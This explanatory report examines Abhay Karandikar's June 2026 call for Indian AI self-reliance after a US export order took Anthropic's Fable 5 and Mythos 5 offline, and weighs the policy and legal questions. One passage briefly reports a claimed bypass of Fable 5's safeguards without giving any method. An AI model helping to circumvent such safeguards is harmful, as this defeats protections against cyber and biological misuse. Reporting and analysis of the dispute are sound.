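# Abhay Karandikar's June 2026 call for Indian self-reliance in AI

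## The US order that took Anthropic's newest models offline

Abhay Karandikar, a member of the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, told the news agency PTI on 18 June 2026 that Anthropic's withdrawal of its newest AI models "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant in technology development". In the interview, which Outlook Business carried, he conceded that India may be lagging in AI infrastructure and hardware but said he thought it was catching up.

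Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Six days before Karandikar spoke, the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using its two newest and most powerful models, and the company had switched both off for everybody in response. India had more at stake than most countries, since Anthropic had ranked it second only to the US in consumer use of Claude in 2025.

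### Some terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models available at a given time. Training produces a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Once loaded onto suitable machines, the weights are for practical purposes the model itself.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and customers send requests over the internet to servers that run the models. Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic can switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download them and run a copy. The developer has no practical way to recall those copies.

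The hardware is mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips developers use to train and run most AI models. Compute is the processing capacity available for that work. Indian budgets use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so ₹1,000 crore is ₹10 billion and ₹1 lakh crore is ₹1 trillion.

An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Before June 2026, the US had controlled AI exports almost entirely by restricting chips. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) traces this policy to October 2022, when the Biden administration moved to cut Chinese firms off from the GPUs they needed to train and run AI models. The June order was the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to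 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### From release to shutdown

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, but gave only a handful of organisations access because it was worried by the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how the model passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

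Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (2:51 am on Saturday in India), three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either of its newest models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

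Under US export rules, "foreign person" covers every individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and every company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore applied to a programmer in Bengaluru and to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the order included its foreign employees.

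Lutnick had not told Anthropic to turn the models off for Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) states explicitly, but the company did so within hours. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. This seems believable because, as Greenberg Traurig explained to clients, many requests reach a model indirectly, through sales software, coding tools and automated agents that other companies have built on it, so a nationality check at Anthropic's own login page would have missed much foreign use. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) remarks in passing that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose, but does not say which.

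All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. On 13 June, Indian customers lost access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which they had had for less than a week, but they could still use the models they had relied on before. Some customers around the world moved to Chinese models in the meantime.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government acted because it believed that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5.

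Anthropic did not dispute that someone had found a weakness, but it disputed the weakness's importance. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that what the bypass yielded was already available from other public models. The company later reported tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched the results that had alarmed officials. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over every narrow flaw would stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and that this order did not meet that description.

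Anthropic was defending its own product. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) presents the company's account alongside a less flattering one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious flaw, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the model or withdraw it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter on 14 June. Their support carries some weight, though outsiders had seen little of the evidence.

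The order also followed an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US government that had nothing to do with India or other foreign customers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly welcomed the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. But the dispute does not fully explain the episode. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model the same month and limited it to vetted partners, also at the government's request.

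### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department's powers here come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer working there, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export.

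BIS normally makes such rules in public and invites comment on them. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The theory works reasonably well for the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The weights are the technology, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them looks like a release of it. Customers, however, never receive the weights. They send a question and get back an answer, and it is unclear whether that counts as an export of the model.

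There are good reasons to doubt it, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* collects most of them. BIS itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The agency has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Export-control experts made much the same point to Reuters early in the dispute. The House of Representatives seems to have had doubts as well. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein observes that the House saw a need for the bill because export controls had not traditionally covered software used over the internet.

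Commerce has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. But according to Harvard Law Review, the regulations already go against this argument in a similar case. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

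The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of a model's answers might themselves count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use items that they control. An answer that helped someone build a controlled tool for cyberattacks might qualify. This may be correct for some answers, but Lutnick's letter did not mention particular kinds of answer. It required a licence for the two models as such, and most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items.

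The order seems to have had a fairly strong legal basis for foreign employees who work with the weights, but a weak one for an ordinary user in Mumbai. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over it on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The strength of the legal argument made no difference to the user in Mumbai at the time, because Anthropic obeyed the order first and objected afterwards, as companies facing criminal penalties generally do. It took the models offline the same evening.

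### What the government left unpublished

The Commerce Department issued the letter privately, but its contents became public after Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published one the next day. The copies show that Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the regulations (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. A clause of the 2018 act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

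The first provision is an odd fit for the order because it deals with a short list of adversaries, whereas the order applied to every country, including India and America's treaty allies. Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries of concern might get hold of the models. He gave no facts showing this was likely and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

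Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for those facts on 18 June, the day of Karandikar's interview. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. They asked what technical evaluations the decision was based on, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would govern a return of access, and who in the administration would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June.

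Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly explained the order when he testified before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no other department had reviewed the order and that an "is informed" letter did not require such a review. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and indicated that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House.

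Commerce has not released the evaluation. Its contents are hard to guess, because Anthropic maintains that researchers at CAISI, the office Kessler pointed to, tested both the original and improved versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A foreign government trying to predict the next such order would have only two statutory references and a general worry about military intelligence to work from, with no threshold that a model has to cross.

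### How access came back

The models returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the public model, remained restricted.

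The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Press reports of the shutdown's length range from two to three weeks. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19, so the figure of "almost three weeks" in Lakshmi T (2026, *Explained*) is about right.

The return had conditions. In a letter that Reuters saw and Sobhan summarises, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company fell short. Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement, promising designated US agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant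 to national security, for testing before a broad release, along with staff and compute to support the work.

Fable 5 also came back with an additional filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programming makes up a disproportionate share of Claude's use in India, so Indian users have probably noticed this more than most.

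Mythos 5 did not return to India with Fable 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, wrote in early July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, while Anthropic and Lutnick both said the controls had been lifted for both models. Most likely, the formal licence requirement had ended but Anthropic was still settling with the government which foreign partners could have the model. The company said on 30 June that it was coordinating with officials over its international partners. In mid-August, according to Lakshmi T, a handful of Indian agencies and companies had the older Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and everyone else was using Claude's regular public models.

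### Access from India since then

Anthropic has replaced both models twice since the summer and still restricts Mythos more tightly than Fable. Fable 5.1 went on general release around the start of September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The current versions date from 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as open to all eligible users and Mythos 5.2 as limited to authorised organisations. *Anthropic unveils two new Claude 5.2 models for advanced coding, cybersecurity* (IANS, 2026), a report from New Delhi, quotes the company saying the same and adds that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. People in India can therefore use the successor to the model they lost in June, and Indian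 organisations can at least apply for the more powerful version.

Anthropic now also serves Claude from data centres inside India, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* presents this as a benefit to banks, insurers and public agencies that want their data processed locally. Local hosting may not help if Washington issues another order. The June order applied to foreign persons wherever they were, so the server's location would not have mattered. Running a model in India presumably also requires a copy of its weights there, and sending weights abroad is much closer to what US law has always meant by an export than answering a foreign user's question from a server in California.

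## What Karandikar argued and whether it follows

### Karandikar and his office

Karandikar is an electrical engineer. His official profile, NITI Aayog's *Prof. Abhay Karandikar*, lists a doctorate from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, two decades on the faculty of IIT Bombay and five and a half years as director of IIT Kanpur. His research is mainly on wireless networks and contributed to two international 5G standards, though he also lists AI and semiconductors among his fields. He was secretary of the Department of Science and Technology, its most senior civil servant, from October 2023 until 18 May 2026.

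While there, he put into operation a ₹1 lakh crore fund that supports research by private companies and start-ups. He may still be right, but he was not a neutral observer, since someone who has spent two and a half years trying to get more research done in India is likely to treat a foreign shutdown as a reason to do more.

The prime minister approved Karandikar's appointment as a full-time member of NITI Aayog in a notification that the Cabinet Secretariat (2026) issued on 24 April. Two more appointments in May brought NITI Aayog to seven full-time members and a vice-chairman, according to ThePrint's *Govt appoints R Balasubramaniam, Joram Aniya as full-time members of NITI Aayog* (2026). He stayed at his old department until 18 May, so he had been in the new job for at most a month when PTI interviewed him.

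The government created NITI Aayog on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. According to its *Objectives and Features*, NITI Aayog designs long-term policies and programmes, advises the central and state governments, monitors how well programmes work, and offers departments a place to settle issues that involve several of them. It can also bring national security into economic policy, but only on subjects the government refers to it.

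NITI Aayog has no funds to allocate. Its predecessor, the Planning Commission, drew up the five-year plans and allocated resources under them, which gave its advice some force. Razdan, in *Confusion persists on NITI Aayog's role*, doubts that NITI Aayog can be effective without that power. Indian Economic Service's *NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India)* also notes that the body cannot influence annual budget allocations.

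A member of NITI Aayog can therefore propose a programme to build AI chips, but cannot fund one, buy GPUs for the state or instruct the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Members do have access to power, since the prime minister chairs the body and approves their appointments. But Karandikar was giving PTI an adviser's opinion, which did not commit the government to anything.

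### The interview of 18 June

PTI's report is short, and several outlets carried the same text. It quotes Karandikar directly in three places and paraphrases the rest.

His main claim was that the shutdown "only reinforces" India's need to become self-reliant in technology development. This is a relatively modest claim, because he treated the need as already established and the June order as further support for it.

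In the version of the quotation that Outlook Business carried, an ellipsis separates Karandikar's remark that India may be lagging in AI infrastructure and hardware from his remark about the shutdown. The words after the ellipsis repeat PTI's own opening sentence nearly word for word, including the phrase "AI giant Anthropic's decision", which people would rarely say aloud. The reporter may have tidied up his words or put the sentence to him as a question. PTI may therefore have linked hardware to the shutdown more closely than he did, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that link.

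On hardware, he said that India does "not have semiconductor chips or platforms" but added, "I think we are catching up". The first claim is too pessimistic if taken literally. Two months later, IANS's *India building domestic capabilities from chip design to indigenous AI models* (2026) reported on an official factsheet that counted seven successfully fabricated chips, some of them made on a 12-nanometre process. He presumably meant AI chips, but for those his claim that India is catching up looks too optimistic. An Indian GPU is still only a target, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. Rakesh Kumar, a US professor who has written a book about chips, says in Business Today's *China is both a model and a warning for India's chip ambitions* (2026) that advanced chip manufacturing is particularly hard for India to enter, at least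 in the medium term.

Karandikar did not say whom India was catching up with, or by what measure. India could easily be making chips that it could not make five years ago and still be as far behind the best foreign GPUs as it was then.

He said India's ability to deploy AI infrastructure at scale was one of its biggest advantages, citing as evidence the country's lead in digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, that public and private services run on). He said the government was developing AI applications in health, agriculture and education, and that NITI Aayog was looking for ways to use AI in services for citizens.

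This is probably his best-supported claim about India's strengths, but it is awkward for his argument because a country can deploy AI widely using somebody else's models, and the more widely it does so, the more it loses when the supplier withdraws them. Indian technologists had already been arguing about this. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts the view of Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, that India should be the world's capital of AI use cases with a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds Indian models. Karandikar's remarks include elements of both positions, and he did not explain how to reconcile them.

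He also said that the IndiaAI Mission had supported at least 12 start-ups developing foundation models. He thought the mission had done a lot in the past year, but that "maybe more needs to be done" given how fast the technology was moving.

He gave no budget or timetable, set no target for an Indian frontier model, and did not define self-reliance. Other officials had been more specific four months earlier, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports a forecast by Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, that India would reach "full-stack sovereignty" in three to five years. The stack is all the layers an AI system depends on, from chips to applications. Singh also defined sovereignty in AI as control over how AI systems are designed, deployed and governed, and said it does not require a country to work in isolation (News On AIR,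 *MeitY Additional Secretary Abhishek Singh says sovereign AI does not mean working*, 2026).

Karandikar seems not to have used the phrase "wake-up call", which some headlines attribute to him. PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant* has the phrase in its headline, followed by a colon and his name, but the article's text neither quotes nor paraphrases him as saying it. Reporters that day instead credited the idea to Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, in Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026).

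Some of the other strong language around the interview is not his either. *NITI Aayog Urges India's AI Self-Reliance After US Export Controls* (Singh, 2026), the version on the news site Rediff, opens with a summary that refers to India's "urgent need". According to a note at the foot of the page, software may have generated such summaries. In the remarks PTI quotes, he says "maybe" twice and "I think" once.

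Others went further than Karandikar. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, had reacted five days earlier, on 13 June. He says in Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) that there is "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability".

### The argument in steps

Karandikar stated one premise and a conclusion. To get from one to the other he needs something like the following:

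1. A US company, acting on its government's orders, withdrew AI models that people in India were using.
2. The same thing could happen again, either to these models or to other technology that India relies on.
3. Losing that technology would do India serious harm.
4. India can protect itself adequately only by developing the technology itself.

Conclusion: India will have to become self-reliant in technology development.

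The middle steps of the argument are a reconstruction, and Karandikar might phrase them differently. Nobody disputes that the withdrawal happened. It is also hard to deny that it could happen again, since Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls and Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models.

The harm from losing access is less certain. Pareekh Jain, an analyst who spoke to Business Today, expects that losing services such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would bring India immediate disruption, higher costs and slower innovation. He also thinks that a lack of access to advanced AI could damage India's reputation as a place to do AI work, which would hurt its IT companies and the offices that multinationals run there. The June cut-off was much milder, since the public in India lost one new model for 19 days and kept the older ones. It is good evidence that Washington is willing to cut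 off foreign users, but we can't infer much from it about how harmful a long or general cut-off would be.

The main problem with the argument is its claim that only domestic development will suffice. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, published the day before the interview, draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. She concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China as a result. The analysts in Business Today similarly consider complete independence neither realistic nor economically desirable. They want India to reduce its dependence where the risk is highest and alternatives are feasible.

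Whether Karandikar's conclusion follows therefore depends largely on what he meant by self-reliance, which he did not define. It follows fairly easily if he meant that India can keep running adequate AI when a foreign supplier cuts it off. But if he meant developing everything at home, from the chip upwards, the June shutdown is not nearly enough to support the conclusion. His reference to chips suggests that he meant at least part of the broader sense.

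The remedy also does not clearly follow from the event. A model was withdrawn in June, but GPUs in India kept working and nobody refused to sell India more. It is not obvious why the withdrawal should lead anyone to worry about hardware.

### Four ways to lose access

Testing this means asking what each proposed remedy would protect against. The table takes four things a foreign supplier or government might do and four things India might have in place. "Indian data centre" means one that an Indian company or the state owns and operates, filled with imported GPUs. "Indian chip" means a GPU that India can design and manufacture without foreign permission. The last two columns cover models whose weights are already on machines in India.

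| What happens | Indian data centre | Indian chip | Indian model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier withdraws a hosted model | No protection by itself | No protection | Can replace it, if good enough | Can replace it, if good enough |
| A US company withdraws its cloud service in India | Replaces the lost machines, if it has room | Useful only once installed in an Indian data centre | Survives if a copy exists elsewhere, but needs machines | Same as an Indian model |
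| The US bars new chip sales | Keeps running, but cannot grow or modernise | Protects, if fast enough and available in quantity | Keeps running, but its successor is harder to train | Keeps running, and foreign developers may publish successors |
| A US company withdraws software support | Keeps running for a time without updates | Protects only if it has its own software | Weights survive, but may need adapting to other systems | Same as an Indian model |

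In June, customers lost access to **hosted models**, and chips were irrelevant to that loss. Customers who lost Fable 5 needed another model, and most had one because Anthropic left Opus 4.8 running. An Indian or open-weight model would also have served, without depending on Anthropic, though how well would depend on the work. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents could probably switch without losing much, while a security team that wanted Mythos 5 for its skill at finding software flaws would have struggled to find a substitute.

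Gupta reports that Indian companies are increasingly evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, open-weight models from Chinese developers, which they can run on domestic infrastructure and adapt freely. Bindra, whom the article quotes, says these models can be significantly cheaper, but warns that the US may interpret their widespread adoption as a geopolitical signal.

A backup model is also of little use to a company that does not know which model it is using. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that some tools built on Claude switch to the newest model automatically, so an Indian company could have moved onto Fable 5 without choosing to and found out only when the model stopped working. The firm advised clients to trace all such connections and decide in advance which to disable and which to reroute.

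**Hosting the model in India** would not have helped in June, because the order depended on the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in a Mumbai data centre on 12 June, it would still have had to cut off a customer in Pune. It also could not have handed the model to the data centre's Indian owner, because that company would have been a foreign person too.

If a US company withdraws its cloud service, the customer loses the rented machines and whatever was running on them. A data centre in India helps only if that company does not control it, and much of what is being built in India is under foreign control. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from ISAS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, notes that India's February budget gave foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on global cloud services provided from Indian data centres. In *India has potential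 to become global use case capital for AI*, MeitY's secretary puts the investments recently announced by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business at around $70 billion. These investments bring jobs and capacity, but the companies remain subject to US law.

The secretary also said that the government was working on sovereign cloud capacity for its own AI use and for certain restricted categories of user. That would help in this case if it could handle the extra work. A model alone would not help, because a company could have a copy of an open-weight model but no computers powerful enough to run it.

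If Washington barred new chip sales, the effects would be gradual. Installed GPUs and the models running on them would keep working, but India could not add capacity or replace old chips with faster ones. Jain sees this as the larger danger, arguing that restrictions are more likely to affect what India can do in future than what it has already installed.

Of the items in the table, only an Indian chip would replace the missing supply. India would also have to be able to manufacture it, since a foreign government could put pressure on a factory abroad. In the meantime, open-weight models would reduce the harm, because training a leading model takes far more compute than running it, and Indian users could download models that others had trained on chips India didn't have to buy. That works only as long as foreign developers keep publishing their weights.

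India has already faced this danger. The Biden administration's proposed AI Diffusion Framework placed India in Tier 2, a middle group of countries that would have faced limits on advanced chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it. Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* reports that MeitY took its concerns about proposed curbs to the office of the national security adviser, although one official said there was no immediate crisis. More recently, in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face curbs because they served as transshipment networks. A country can evidently lose access to chips because the US government fears how China will use them.

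**Software support.** GPUs depend on software from their maker, and AI developers build their own tools on top of it. Sarvam trained its leading models on thousands of imported Nvidia H100 chips, using Nvidia's Megatron-LM and NeMo software frameworks. If Nvidia stopped supporting Indian customers, their machines would keep running. Shah told Business Today that contracts protect installed GPUs and that nobody is likely to switch them off overnight. He would not entirely rule out software restrictions, though he thought these could lead to contract disputes.

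More likely, existing systems would gradually become outdated as operators missed security fixes and improvements. Eventually, a new model would need a version of the software that they did not have. Operators could move to another maker's chips, but Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research calls this "slow, costly and operationally risky" for a team that has built deeply around one ecosystem. An Indian chip would also need mature software of its own, or few developers would want to use it, however well it performed.

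### The best case for hardware

Karandikar has a good reply to the complaint that chips had nothing to do with the June shutdown, which is that a substitute model is only as secure as the compute it runs on. If an Indian hospital group replaces Claude with a model whose weights it holds, but runs that model on machines rented from Amazon or Microsoft, it still depends on a service that the US government can restrict. It therefore needs compute that is in Indian hands. The GPUs in an Indian data centre will age, and their replacements come mostly from Nvidia, so eventually the group also needs a supply of chips that no foreign government can stop.

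This reply is sound, though limited, and has some historical support. The US had been restricting AI chips since 2022, long before it restricted a model, and India had already come close to facing limits, so an Indian planner had reason to worry about GPUs before Fable 5 existed. The June order adds evidence that the US was prepared to apply a control to every foreign country at once, including friendly ones, without notice. That is relevant to chips even though the order did not mention them, and it is probably the best way to understand Karandikar's "reinforces".

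The reply is much stronger for data centres than for chips. An Indian-owned data centre with imported GPUs could keep running a downloaded model during another order like June's, and during a ban on new chips for as long as its machines stayed useful. Indian companies can have this kind of protection now. An Indian GPU would add protection against a long embargo, which would be more serious but, on the record so far, is less likely for India. Kumar's assessment suggests that India is a long way from manufacturing such a chip at home.

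Gogia's advice to Business Today follows roughly this order. He wants India to concentrate on "inference sovereignty", the ability to run models under its own control. He would begin by making AI systems portable between suppliers, building fallbacks for critical systems and securing audit and exit rights in contracts. None of these steps requires a chip factory, and a ministry could start on them this year. Karandikar didn't mention any of this to PTI, but the interview was short and may not reflect all his views.

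India may have a better reason than self-reliance to build technology at home. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) urges India to ask what the world needs instead of what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. If India made something that other countries could not easily do without, a government thinking of cutting India off would have to consider what it might lose in return. India would not need to make everything for this to work, but it would have to choose what to make, and Karandikar did not say what he would choose.

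## How the government's plan for domestically controlled AI took shape

On 15 June, three days before Karandikar's interview, the Economic Times reported that the Indian government was working on computing facilities and AI systems under domestic control. According to the story, which other outlets carried the same day, the government had asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to close them. Any recommendations will probably build on the IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024 and had spent very little of its money by the end of 2025.

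### The IndiaAI Mission

*India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) dates India's progress in AI from the doctrine of "AI for All" in NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy document. By October 2023 MeitY was considering a cluster of 25,000 GPUs that would cost ₹8,000–10,000 crore. Start-ups and chief executives had been petitioning the government about computing capacity, which was scarce and expensive. IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* (2023) lists the sovereignty of Indian data among the project's benefits.

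The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore to spend over five years. That was slightly more than the top of MeitY's earlier estimate, but the money had to cover much more than GPUs, and the government now promised only "10,000 or more" of those. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, sets out seven components:

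- shared computing capacity, built with private companies, and a marketplace for AI services
- an innovation centre to develop Indian foundation models
- a platform for non-personal datasets
- applications for problems that ministries and state governments put forward
- university courses, and data and AI labs in smaller cities
- finance for start-ups
- tools and guidelines for safe and trusted AI

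Compute gets the largest share of the India AI Mission fund, at ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament reported by Agrawal (2024) in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*. The innovation centre gets ₹1,971.37 crore (19%), which leaves about ₹3,840 crore for everything else.

Sahdev (2026) objects to this split in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and that GPUs are nearly worthless within about eight years. He sees India's many languages as its real advantage, so he thinks the money should go into data. This criticism seems fair if the programme is meant to make AI cheaper for start-ups. It is less convincing if the aim is to protect India from being cut off by foreign suppliers, because falling prices don't help a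 country that may not be able to buy.

NITI Aayog's role is advisory. The Free Press Journal credits it with suggesting the mission, but a division of the Digital India Corporation, a body under MeitY, runs the programme. Private companies buy the GPUs and rent them out through the mission, which subsidises the rent.

### How much it has spent

A parliamentary committee examined the mission's spending in early 2026. The table combines the committee's figures, as reported in ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), with figures from *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Amounts are in crores of rupees, and the financial year runs from April to March.

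| Financial year | Available to the mission | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 800, cut from 2,000 | 256.86 by December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 (MeitY had asked for 2,000) | Year in progress |

By December 2025 the mission had spent about ₹276 crore, less than 3% of what the Cabinet had approved. Even if it spends all the money available to it up to March 2027, it will have used only about 18% of the approved amount after three of its five years.

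Officials told the committee that setting up the institution, consulting stakeholders and finalising guidelines had taken time, and that the work had recently sped up. The design of the compute subsidy is probably another reason. Companies pay for the hardware, so the mission could add more than 38,000 GPUs before the government had spent much on them.

The committee also complained that MeitY "has not been able to convince the Ministry of Finance" to give it the funds it needed. A finance ministry has little reason to double the budget of a programme that spent 11% of its allocation in its first year.

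The size of the outlay was therefore not the immediate obstacle to the plan reported in June. The government could have increased the mission's activity several times over without approving new money, as long as the finance ministry released what the Cabinet had already approved and MeitY spent it. NITI Aayog does not control the release or the spending of those funds.

### The story of 15 June

In its retelling, the Free Press Journal said the US restrictions on Anthropic had prompted the government "to think of building indigenous AI infrastructure". It described a strategy to limit the damage from any future restrictions on access to frontier technologies. The government would use NITI Aayog's recommendations either to widen the IndiaAI Mission or to start a new scheme, and would seek more data centres in India so that processing stayed in the country. The Economic Times also mentioned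 fiscal incentives and training.

This account is weakly sourced because it relies on one unnamed official. It includes no new budget, deadline or terms of reference for the review. The account is clear that the government had not yet decided between a wider mission and a new scheme, so "plan" overstates what existed in June.

The original story also gives the US order less prominence. It opens by listing the aims as government use of AI and skills, both already part of the IndiaAI Mission. On its own, the retelling's first sentence suggests that the government started from nothing after losing Fable 5, but the article later describes the mission and the possibility of expanding it.

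The dates also make it unlikely that the order was the sole cause of the review. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic early on Saturday 13 June, Indian time, and the Economic Times story appeared the following Monday. If the order alone had caused the review, the government would have had to settle on a strategy and commission NITI Aayog over a weekend. Governments sometimes move that fast, but a review of this kind was due in any case.

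MeitY's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced a second phase of the mission on 30 January. *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* (Athrady, 2026) reports that he said the first phase would end in five to six months, consultations on the second would begin soon, and the second would have significantly more money. That timeline put the end of the first phase in July, so an official asked about the next phase in mid-June would have had something to say even if Anthropic's models had never gone offline.

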